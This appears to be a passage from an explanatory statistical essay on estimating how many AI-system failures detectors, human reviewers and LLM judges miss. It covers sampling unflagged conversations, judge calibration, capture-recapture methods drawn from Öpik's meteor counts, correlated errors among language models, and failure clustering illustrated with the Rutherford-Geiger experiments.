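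In the running example, the detector flagged about 1,040 of the million conversations it examined. The other 999,000 or so contain the 60 failures it missed. A random sample of them contains real failures in their real proportions, and it may turn up a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant. The trouble is the number of conversations people have to read:

| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Missed failures found, on average | Chance of finding none |
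|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 12 | almost 0 |

Reading 50,000 conversations at two minutes each takes nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person, and the resulting estimate is still imprecise. If the reviewers find three failures, the 95 percent range for the number of failures the detector missed runs from about 12 to 175, which puts its efficiency between 0.19 and 0.76. They would have to read about 200,000 conversations to match the precision of 50 planted failures. If they read only 10,000 and find no failures, they can rule out only that the detector missed more than about 300.

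Small reviews are useful for common errors but often miss rare ones. For *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026), people checked 1,022 automatically scored outputs that had been flagged for closer review and a sample of 300 from the rest. They overrode fewer labels in the unflagged sample, which suggests that the scoring handled most routine cases consistently. But if an error affects one output in a thousand, a sample of 300 has about a three in four chance of containing no examples of it.

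The reviewers also miss failures, and they miss a larger share when failures are rare. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which undergraduates classified the same kind of blood cells. When 10 percent of the images showed blasts, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the blasts. A majority vote of seven students didn't help, because when most people misclassify an image, the vote is usually wrong too. The missed failures in the example are more than a thousand times rarer than those blasts.

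If reviewers missed half of the failures, they would find an average of 1.5 in 50,000 conversations instead of three. False alarms are at least as troublesome. A reviewer who wrongly reports one clean conversation in 10,000 would add five false failures to the three real ones, so a second person should check every reported failure. Planting known failures in the sample would show what share the reviewers miss.

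### Reading more where the score is high

Many detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. If the score is any good, many of the missed failures will sit just below the threshold, and reviewers can concentrate there. They then correct for the uneven sampling with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

estimated missed failures = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the reviewed conversations. Here yᵢ is 1 if conversation i contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the probability that conversation i would be selected for review.

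Suppose a team can afford 10,000 readings. It takes half of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and 5,000 of the remaining 989,000 or so. A failure from the high-scoring group counts as 2, and one from the rest counts as about 198. The result depends on where the 60 missed failures are:

| Sampling | Where the 60 missed failures are | Found, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
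|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 0.6 | 77 |
| By score | All in the high-scoring group | 30 | 8 |
| By score | 45 in the high-scoring group, 15 in the rest | 22.6 | 55 |
| By score | All in the rest | 0.3 | 109 |

The gain over a plain random sample is very large if all 60 failures have high scores. If they all have low scores, the team finds on average half as many failures as a plain random sample would, and about three times in four it finds none and estimates zero.

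The 45-and-15 case is more misleading because the reviewers find about 22 failures, so the review looks successful. The estimate is right on average, but in about 93 percent of samples the reviewers find no low-scoring failure and estimate roughly 45. In nearly all the others they find one, which counts as 198 failures and raises the estimate to about 240. The team would hardly ever get an estimate near the true total of 60.

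Researchers who estimate rare failure rates by sampling a model's outputs have run into the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the sampling neglects some of the ways a failure can happen, the weights can become extremely large and the estimate can collapse. In the experiments of *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the reweighted estimates with the poorest coverage were far below the true count, or far above it when a single rare failure accounted for the whole estimate.

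Pinterest has used score-weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set each item's sampling weight to its number of views multiplied by (s + ε), where s is a risk score and ε a small constant. The constant gives items with very low scores some chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased, but a rare low-scoring violation can still carry a huge weight in the estimate. Raising s to a higher power concentrates the sample further on high-scoring items, and in their simulations precision fell sharply at powers above about 2.

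Leipus's master's thesis at Vilnius University, introduced earlier for its label correction, compares targeted with random sampling in a simulated marketplace of a million listings. Between 0.1 and 5 percent of the listings were counterfeit. A classifier caught 85 percent of the counterfeits and wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine listings, while the human moderators caught 90 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent. Leipus ran each design 200 times and estimated the prevalence as

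p = (1/N) Σ (1/πᵢ) (hᵢ − β) / (α − β)

where N is the number of listings and hᵢ the moderator's verdict (1 for counterfeit, 0 for genuine). The moderators' detection efficiency is α and their false-alarm rate is β.

The random designs reviewed 5 or 10 percent of all listings. The targeted designs reviewed 60 to 95 percent of the listings that the classifier flagged and 5 or 20 percent of the others. All the targeted designs had smaller errors than the 5 percent random sample, but only one did better than the 10 percent sample. Leipus presents this as evidence that targeting is efficient, but the comparison is uneven because that one design reviewed about 28 percent of the marketplace when 0.5 percent of listings were counterfeit. By Leipus's formula and error rates, a random sample of that size would have had an error about a tenth smaller than that design's.

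The moderators' false alarms explain the disappointing result. A moderator wrongly flags one genuine listing in 20, and when the design samples only 5 percent of the low-risk listings, each mistake in that sample counts 20 times. Score-weighted sampling therefore works best when reviewers rarely raise false alarms and few failures have low scores. A team can check the second condition only by reading many low-scoring conversations.

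### Calibrating a language-model judge

When the detector is a language model acting as a judge, researchers usually measure its errors with a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Comparing the two sets of marks gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the Rogan-Gladen formula.

Lee and colleagues use the variance formula given earlier to include the uncertainty in both rates in their interval. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to calculate each rate. For a judge that made no mistakes on 30 examples, the formula then uses a rate of 31/32 instead of 1.

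The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They repeatedly used a random 10 percent of the human votes for calibration and the rest for testing. For six models, the 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, though they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven judges examined, the variance of the corrected estimate was no lower than that of an estimate calculated directly from the same number of human votes. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge did give a corrected estimate with lower variance.

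There are several other ways to use the labels:

- Fiedler calculates intervals by bootstrap, redrawing the calibration and test items at random many times and repeating the whole calculation. The best-behaved method in Fiedler's comparisons, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on the full set and on the labelled set. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero.
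- *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small set with both kinds of label and a much larger one with only the judge's.
- *Noisy but Valid* (2026) moves the pass mark. If a company tolerates 100 failures per million, a judge with an efficiency of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.999 should raise about 1,040 flags per million at that limit, so the company tests the flag rate against 1,040.

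All of these methods are hard to apply to rare failures, because a random sample will probably contain none. At the rate in the running example, a random calibration set of 200 conversations would contain 0.02 failures on average. The evaluators therefore have to find or plant failures, and the accuracy of the calibration depends on how well those failures represent the ones that occur in actual use.

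Researchers also need examples from every group they want to compare. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how many web pages contain AI-generated text, using a sample of 5.1 million pages. One of their detectors caught only 15 percent of AI-generated text on a multilingual benchmark, so they used it only for English. They let the detectors' error rates vary by language, and let the false alarm rates also vary by kind of site. They measured false alarms partly on pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, much as Geiger and Marsden counted flashes with the metal plate removed. Their 95 percent interval for August 2026, 22.9 to 24.4 percent of pages, accounts for uncertainty in the detectors' error rates. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce judges' biases, warns that its method may not protect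 groups absent from the calibration data.

### When the efficiency is unknown but constant

When nobody can measure the efficiency well, comparisons may still be possible, as in Geiger and Marsden's relative tests of 1913. Suppose an old version of an AI system had 40 confirmed failures and a new version has 20 in the same number of examined conversations. If the detector catches the same share d of each version's failures, then

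20 / 40 = (d × new failures) / (d × old failures)

and d cancels. The best estimate is that failures have halved, whether the efficiency is 0.4 or 0.04. Chance still matters, and with counts this small the 95 percent range for the ratio is about 0.29 to 0.86.

False alarms don't cancel in this comparison. In the running example, halving the failures would reduce the raw flags by only 2 percent, from 1,040 per million to 1,020. The comparison needs confirmed failures, or a detector with so few false alarms that they hardly affect either count.

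Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine models that can interpret images on politically sensitive subjects, in Chinese and English, and collected 21,708 responses. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, marked 10.91 percent as favouring the Chinese government's official narrative. Three human experts labelled 200 of the responses. The judge caught only 44 percent of those that most of the experts marked as favouring the narrative, but rarely raised a false alarm. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the 10.91 percent as an "at least" figure and base their main conclusions on comparisons.

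The judge marked 15.98 percent of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85 percent of responses to English ones. If it caught 44 percent of failures in both languages and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be about 36 and 13 percent, and their ratio would still be 2.7. Yang and colleagues report odds ratios, where the effect of missed failures cancels only approximately at rates this high. Correcting for the misses would raise the odds ratio from 3.1 to 3.7, so the uncorrected figure would understate the effect of language.

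The lower bound holds only because this behaviour is fairly common. In the human-labelled sample, the judge wrongly marked 1.9 percent of the responses that the experts had cleared. At that false-alarm rate, the judge would overstate any true rate below about 3 percent. False alarms alone could account for the 1.6 percent rate measured for non-Chinese models answering in English.

Their comparison between Chinese and non-Chinese models is less reliable, because the judge missed a larger share of the cases from non-Chinese models. In the human-labelled sample, it missed all 6 of those cases and 17 of the 35 from Chinese models. By the judge's counts, the behaviour is 3.24 times as common in Chinese models, but the human majority labels and a second judge, GPT-5.5, both give a ratio of about 1.6. Yang and colleagues treat 3.24 as an upper bound. Six cases are very few, but the direction of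 the error is clear enough that 3.24 should not be read as the true ratio.

Unequal efficiency can reverse a comparison between models. On the biology questions where Fiedler found that the same judge graded one model's answers much more accurately than another's, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge's raw scores put Gemma about 13 points behind. Correcting them with a single calibration for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model before assuming they are the same.

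A detector's efficiency can also change over time. A new version of the system may fail in less obvious ways, or the company may update the detector. If failures become rarer, Epping and colleagues' results suggest that human reviewers will miss a larger share of them, so the count will fall by a larger percentage than the failures did.

A team can allow for this by estimating how much the efficiency could plausibly have changed. If it was between 0.3 and 0.5 for each version, the fall from 40 confirmed failures to 20 would mean that the new version has between 30 and 83 percent as many failures as the old one, before allowing for chance. The efficiency would have to have halved to account for the whole fall.

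## Can two imperfect detectors reveal what both missed?

Planting failures and reading unflagged conversations both test a detector against failures that somebody already knows about. The astronomer Ernst Öpik developed a method for counting meteors that doesn't need known cases. In *A Statistical Method of Counting Shooting Stars* (1922), he compared the records of people who watched the same part of the sky at the same time, and used each person's list to work out how many meteors the others had missed. He called this the double count.

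Suppose N meteors appear. Observer A records n₁ of them, observer B records n₂, and m meteors are on both lists. A therefore saw m of B's n₂ meteors. If A saw the same share of all the meteors as of B's, that share is m/n₂, and

N = n₁ / (m/n₂) = n₁n₂ / m

The meteors B saw can be used to measure A's detection efficiency, as planted failures would be, and vice versa, so neither efficiency has to be known beforehand. But the formula assumes *independence*, meaning that A must be just as likely to see a meteor that B missed as one that B saw.

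### Meteors over Tashkent

Öpik tried the method on the Perseid shower of August 1920. On five nights, three observers at the Tashkent observatory stood 100 to 200 metres apart and watched the same region of sky. Each dictated to an assistant the time, brightness, position and direction of every meteor they saw. Together they saw 629 different meteors in that region. Öpik matched the records by time, brightness and position, and calculated that there would be at most one false match in about 600 meteors.

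The table shows the counts for observers A and B in one part of the region. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and a larger number means a fainter meteor. Öpik adjusted the counts slightly because the observers favoured whole magnitudes.

| Magnitude | A saw | B saw | Both saw | Estimated total | Seen by any of the three observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter than 2.7 | 60 | 52 | 45 | 69 | 75 |
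| 3.0 | 38 | 40 | 27 | 56 | 59 |
| 3.5 | 42 | 47 | 25 | 79 | 76 |
| 4.0 | 27 | 33 | 11 | 81 | 63 |
| 4.5 | 15 | 16 | 1 | 240 | 40 |
| 5.0 | 12 | 13 | 0 | none | 28 |

The estimate for the brightest meteors is 69, which can't be right, because the three observers together saw 75. A and B saw 67 between them, so the estimate implies that they both missed only two, but the third observer, C, saw eight that they had both missed. The standard error is about 2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Position in the sky probably mattered. Öpik found that observers saw a larger share of meteors near the centre of the region than near its boundaries, so A and B were both more likely to miss a meteor near the edge.

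At magnitude 4.5 the formula gives 240, when only 40 were seen. The true number may well have been that high, since faint meteors are easy to miss, but the estimate depends on a single shared meteor. A second one would have halved it. A later version of the formula, due to Chapman, is steadier for small counts:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 135. For the faintest class, A and B had no meteors in common, so Öpik's formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

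### Why pooling gives too low a total

Ignoring brightness and using only the totals gives a lower estimate. A saw 194 meteors, B saw 201, and both saw 109, which gives an estimate of 358 meteors overall. Adding the separate estimates for the first five brightness classes gives about 526, even though this leaves out the faintest class. Pooling those same five classes gives only 314.

Most of the meteors on B's list were fairly bright, and A was good at seeing bright meteors. In those five classes A saw 58 percent of B's meteors, but only 35 percent of the estimated 526. The pooled formula applies the 58 percent to all meteors, so it underestimates how many were missed. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate of 240 for the faintest class is unreliable, but over the four brightest classes pooling still gives a lower total (266) than adding the class estimates (286).

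Some algebra shows what is going on. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two observers' average chances of seeing a meteor, and let c be the covariance between those chances from one meteor to another. The expected overlap is then N(p₁p₂ + c), and the formula gives roughly

estimate / N = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

When the same meteors are hard for both observers to see, c is positive and the estimate is too low. Öpik warned that the equations hold only for meteors of about the same brightness in a limited part of the sky.

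### From meteors to software

Ecologists call the same calculation *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The marked share of the second batch estimates the share of the whole population caught the first time. According to Nichols in *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, most of the method's early development took place in wildlife management and animal ecology because nearly every way of surveying animals misses some of them.

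Geiger also used a double count. In 1924 he and a colleague named Werner watched one zinc sulphide screen through a microscope with two eyepieces, and each marked a moving tape when he saw a flash. According to ORAU, they multiplied their two counts and divided by the number of simultaneous marks. This corrects for flashes that the observers missed. It can't correct for particles that made no visible flash, such as the 15 percent that Geiger and Marsden had allowed for in 1913, because neither observer could mark them.

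Particle physicists later had people scan records for particle tracks, and *A Comparison of Some Models in Visual Scanning Experiments* (1973) compares ways of estimating how many tracks the scanners missed. Software engineers applied the idea to code inspection, treating each inspector's list of defects as a separate capture. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) studied the smallest case, with only two lists.

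### Classifiers, reviewers and complaints

In the running example, a detector examined half of 2,000,000 conversations and people confirmed 40 failures. Suppose the company also checks the month's user complaints and finds 30 failures, six of which are among the 40. The double count gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 6, or 200, which agrees with the earlier estimate but doesn't require planted failures. The 95 percent range is wider, from about 103 to 387, because the estimate depends on an overlap of only six failures.

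Now suppose that half of the 200 failures are obvious and half are subtle. The detector records 35 percent of the obvious ones and 5 percent of the subtle ones. Users complain about 27 percent and 3 percent. The two lists still have 40 and 30 failures, but they share between nine and ten, and the estimate falls to about 125. This is the same problem as with the meteors, but a company may not know which failures were subtle.

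Detectors that specialise in different failures make the estimate too high. If users instead complained about 3 percent of the failures that the detector finds easy and 27 percent of those it finds hard, the lists would share only two or three failures, and the estimate would be about 500. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found similar specialisation in security reviews of code. Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection flaw on a conventional scanner's list but only 8 percent of the flaws involving resource limits.

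Human review is a poor second detector here, because a random sample small enough to read would probably share no failures with the classifier's list. Reviewers who only confirm what the classifier flagged aren't a second detector, since their list can't contain anything the classifier missed. The company also has to keep complaints separate from automated checks, because if each complaint causes the classifier to examine that conversation, the overlap grows and the estimated total shrinks.

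Mistakes in the lists can also distort the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and create a "ghost" that they never catch again. The ghost lengthens a list without adding to the overlap, which raises the estimate. If a fifth of the entries on the complaints list weren't really failures and matched nothing on the other list, the estimate would be 25 percent too high.

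A company can at least show how much its answer depends on independence. The number of failures that both detectors missed is

hidden = Γ × (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m

where Γ is an odds ratio: the odds that users complain about a failure the detector recorded, divided by the odds for one it missed. With independence Γ is 1, and the example has 34 × 24 / 6 = 136 failures on neither list, besides the 64 on at least one. If Γ were 2, the total would be 336 instead of 200. If it were one half, the total would be 132. The obvious and subtle failures above correspond to a Γ of about 2.2. Two lists contain no information about Γ, so somebody has to choose a plausible range from what they know of the detectors.

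### What a third detector adds

A third list does give some information about dependence. For Tashkent's brightest meteors, A alone saw 8, B alone saw 4 and C alone saw 8. A and B shared 9 that C missed, A and C shared 7, B and C shared 3, and all three saw 36. Öpik's formula for three independent observers is

N = S / [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)]

where S is the number of different meteors they saw. It gives 76, only one more than the 75 on the lists. But if the observers had been independent, C should have had two or three meteors that neither of the others saw, and C had eight. With A and B alone, there would have been no sign of this.

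Statisticians can drop the assumption that each pair is independent, and assume only that the dependence between any two observers is the same whether or not the third saw the meteor. The estimated number that all three missed is then

(36 × 8 × 4 × 8) / (9 × 7 × 3) = 49

so the total rises from 76 to 124. The 95 percent range for the 49 runs from about 6 to 390. The same seven counts support either total, depending on the model, and the more cautious model needs far more data than Öpik had.

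A third observer also helped Öpik with the faintest meteors, none of which A and B had both recorded. He assumed that faintness reduced all three observers' chances of seeing a meteor by the same factor, and fitted one curve to the whole data set. According to that curve, even a perfectly attentive observer would record only 46 percent of meteors at magnitude 4 and 10 percent at magnitude 5. The 28 faintest meteors in the table would then represent roughly 100 to 190 actual meteors, depending on their position and how hazy the nights were. This estimate is better than none, but it depends on the shape of the curve as much as on the 28 meteors.

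Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents. The study estimated the number of actions missing from every log rather than the number of failures, but the problem is the same. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger kept the true count of actions. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that delivered two activity logs, then used those logs and a record of the environment's final state to estimate how many actions had occurred. On average, nearly 7 percent of the actions were in no log.

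In the main test, the 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults, and counting them all as misses gives 269 of 300. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of about 330. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so their overlap was almost no help in estimating what was missing from both. The final state was useful because it didn't depend on the components that failed.

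The method could also go wrong without any warning in the results. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval barely widened, but it contained the true count less than 19 percent of the time. In another, Theodoro matched records by an action's effect rather than by an exact identifier. Different actions with the same effect then looked identical, and in one of two environments the interval contained the true count only 40 percent of the time, down from about 95 percent.

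Adding more detectors doesn't help with failures that none of them can catch. Suppose an AI system gives a plausible but wrong drug dose. If the classifier doesn't check doses, the reviewers don't know the correct dose, and users never find out, the failure is missing from all three lists and therefore from every overlap. The estimated total therefore covers only failures that at least one detector had some chance of recording.

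### Do different language models miss the same failures?

A second language model is the cheapest second detector, but it is useful for a double count only if different models make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar question on human programmers. They had 27 programmers from two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to one another, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

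In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The agents came from several companies and wrote in three languages, but many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

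Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs written by twelve models. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another independently fails F₂, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures, which is Öpik's formula rearranged for a known total. Programs from different models shared far more failures than that, though fewer than programs from the same model did. Majority voting among five programs achieved only 44 percent of the improvement expected if their failures were independent.

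These experiments are about models that fail, and a double count needs to know about models that fail to notice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is closer to the point. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and with k judges and an average correlation φ the effective number of independent votes is

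k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Human panels were roughly twice as independent as the models. The items were often ambiguous, which may explain some of the agreement, but even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were worth fewer than three independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labels on shopping products, with 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes.

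For two judges that each catch a share p of failures, with a correlation of φ between their catches, a double count finds on average

p / [p + φ(1 − p)]

of the true total. At p = 0.4 and φ = 0.39, it would estimate about 126 failures when there were 200. Kohli's correlation covers all kinds of error, so the figure for missed failures could be higher or lower.

Visokay and colleagues measured shared misses for detectors of AI-generated text. One detector missed 4 percent of the texts that a second detector from the same developer caught, but 36 percent of the texts that the second missed. That is an odds ratio of 13.5, so a double count with these two would estimate less than a tenth of the actual number of texts that both missed. A detector of a different design isn't necessarily independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded 84 items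 on which a specialised decision model had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

Using better models as detectors may not help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

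The correlation also varies a lot by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 quite different tasks, found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini models and an average of 0.90 among a group of other leading models. A company can't look up the right figure for its own detectors, so it would do better to pair a language model with something that has different evidence, such as users who discover that a booking doesn't exist, or a database that shows what the system did.

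### Hidden failures and hidden kinds of failure

A double count estimates how many failures occurred, but not how many *kinds* of failure remain undiscovered. A company could have thousands of hidden failures of one familiar kind, or a handful that are each new. One list of failures is enough to estimate the number of kinds, provided somebody has sorted it by kind.

Suppose the 40 confirmed failures fall into ten kinds, which occurred 14, 9, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. The *Good-Turing estimator* takes the share of failures whose kind has appeared exactly once:

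chance that the next recorded failure is a new kind = f₁ / n = 4 / 40 = 10 percent

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of failures. To see why, take any one failure off the list and ask whether its kind appears among the other 39. For four of the 40 it doesn't, so each of those four would have been a surprise. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had devised it while breaking the Enigma code. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

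The 10 percent is a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees with 95 percent confidence that, for any mix of kinds, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n). For 40 failures, that limit is 83 percentage points, too large to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 10,000 failures. The error is usually much smaller than this worst case, but 40 failures is still a very small sample.

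The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of unseen kinds. If f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, then

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 4² / (2 × 2) = 4

so there are probably at least 14 kinds in all. The estimate is a lower bound because it is exact only when every kind is equally common. If the kinds vary, there can be any number of very rare ones that leave no trace in a list of 40. It also moves around a good deal. One more failure of a kind seen once would make f₁ and f₂ both 3, and the estimate would fall from 4 unseen kinds to 1.5.

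*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related estimator to judge how many things, such as mathematical theorems, a language model knows but hasn't yet written down. There too, items that appear once or twice provide most of the information about those that haven't appeared. For AI failures, this method works only for kinds of failure the detector can catch. A kind the detector always misses is never counted, so it adds nothing to f₁.

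The answer also depends on how finely the failures are sorted. Treating "wrong date" and "wrong time" as separate kinds, instead of counting both as "wrong booking details", leaves more kinds seen only once, which tends to raise both estimates. Repetition lowers them. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyses sequences in which every item comes in a run of two or more. If the runs average three items and nearly every run introduces a new kind, the next item is new about a third of the time. But almost no kind appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is close to zero.

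## What if the failures are not independent of one another?

The error on the estimate of 200 failures is valid only if the failures were independent of one another. Rutherford and Geiger had to check the same assumption about alpha particles. When flashes were scarce, they came unevenly, with none for a while and then several in quick succession. An atom that emitted a particle might have set off its neighbours, which would have made the particles arrive in bursts.

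### The test of 1910

Rutherford, Geiger and Bateman (1910) tested this in *The probability variations in the distribution of α particles*. A small disk coated with polonium sent particles onto a zinc sulphide screen. Each time a particle made the screen flash, the observer closed an electric circuit by hand, which marked a moving paper tape. They counted about 2,000 flashes a day for five days, moving the polonium closer to the screen each day to make up for its decay. They then divided the tape into 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds, which held 10,097 flashes in total, an average of 3.87 per interval.

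| Flashes in the interval | Intervals observed | Intervals expected (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 54 |
| 1 | 203 | 210 |
| 2 | 383 | 407 |
| 3 | 525 | 525 |
| 4 | 532 | 508 |
| 5 | 408 | 394 |
| 6 | 273 | 254 |
| 7 | 139 | 140 |
| 8 | 45 | 68 |
| 9 | 27 | 29 |
| 10 or more | 16 | 17 |

Rutherford and Geiger judged the agreement by eye. The next year, Snow calculated in *Note on the Paper by Prof. E. Rutherford, F.R.S., and H. Geiger* that chance alone would produce a worse fit about one time in six. More than half of the discrepancy came from the intervals with eight flashes.

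A simpler check for bursts is to compare the variance of the counts with their mean, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. Here the variance is about 3.7 and the mean is 3.87. If the particles had always arrived in pairs, the variance would have been about twice the mean.

The mathematician Harry Bateman supplied the theory. Suppose the chance of a flash in a very short time dt is μdt, whatever has happened before. There are then two ways to have n + 1 flashes by time t + dt. Either all of them came by time t and none in dt, or n came by time t and one in dt. If Wₙ(t) is the probability of n flashes by time t, then

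Wₙ₊₁(t + dt) = (1 − μdt) Wₙ₊₁(t) + μdt Wₙ(t)

Solving this for each n in turn gives the Poisson formula. Because the flashes passed the test, a physicist who had counted 10,000 of them could give the error as the square root of the count, which is 100, or 1 percent, without repeating the experiment. If the flashes had come in pairs, the error would have been about 141.

### Bursts that a detector hides

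The 1910 screen caught only the particles emitted in a narrow range of directions. If atoms had emitted particles in groups, the screen would usually have caught at most one from each group, and the flashes would still have looked random. For *The Probability Distribution of the Time Intervals of α Particles*, Marsden and Barratt (1911) therefore placed their source between two facing screens, with an observer at each, to catch nearly every particle. Flashes from uranium still came at random. With actinium emanation, a radioactive gas, nearly half the flashes came in simultaneous pairs. When Marsden and Barratt counted each pair as one flash, the gaps between flashes again fitted the theory.

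A detector of AI failures can hide clusters in the same way. Suppose each cause produces five failures close together, and the detector records each failure independently with probability p. The ratio of the variance of the recorded counts to their mean is then 1 + 4p. This ratio is 1.8 at p = 0.2 but only 1.04 at p = 0.01, which is too close to 1 to distinguish using a month of daily counts. At p = 0.01, the simple counting error would therefore be nearly right for the recorded failures, but not for the actual ones. An actual monthly total that averaged 200 would vary by about 32 from month to month, instead of the 14 expected if failures were independent.

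Chance can also produce what looks like a cluster. When events are random, short gaps are more common than long ones. In one record from Rutherford and Geiger's experiments, the gaps averaged 1.93 seconds, but 3,106 of the 7,564 were shorter than one second, close to the 3,059 expected by chance. Geiger and Marsden had reported that 10 percent of the particles from another actinium source seemed to come in pairs, but Marsden and Barratt later found that chance could explain the pairs. Three failures in one afternoon may also be a coincidence, unless they share something such as a prompt or a bug.

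### Why AI failures would often fail the test

Copies of an AI model have the same learned parameters, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Companies also add a fixed set of instructions, called a prompt template, to their users' requests, and one bad line in the template can cause the same failure in thousands of conversations.

Users share methods that work, so one failure can lead to others, much as Rutherford and Geiger worried that one event in polonium might set off others. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, note that people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any authority could act.

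Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a cluster of failures from August 2025. A bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The bug affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour. A user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got many bad answers. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

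Models from different companies often fail together too, as the experiments with AI-written programs showed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

### What clusters do to the error

In the running example, people confirmed 40 failures, and each failure had a 20 percent chance of being recorded. Suppose the causes of failures occur independently, and cause i produces kᵢ recorded failures, which we call its size. The number of causes of any given size then follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean. Each cause of size k adds k failures to the count, so these causes contribute k² times that variance to the variance of the count.

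Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, show that the variance of the total is the expected number of causes times the average of k². The sum of the squared cluster sizes estimates this from a single month of data. Dividing by the detection probability gives

error of the estimate = √(Σ kᵢ²) / p

| How the 40 confirmed failures group | Σ kᵢ² | Error on the estimate of 200 | Equivalent number of independent failures |
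|---|---|---|---|
| 40 single failures | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Eight clusters of five | 200 | 71 | 8 |
| One cluster of 33 and seven single failures | 1,096 | 166 | 1.5 |

The last column is the squared total count divided by Σ kᵢ². Eight clusters of five have the same relative error as eight independent failures, about 35 percent. Including the uncertainty in the detector's efficiency raises the three errors to about 47, 79 and 169.

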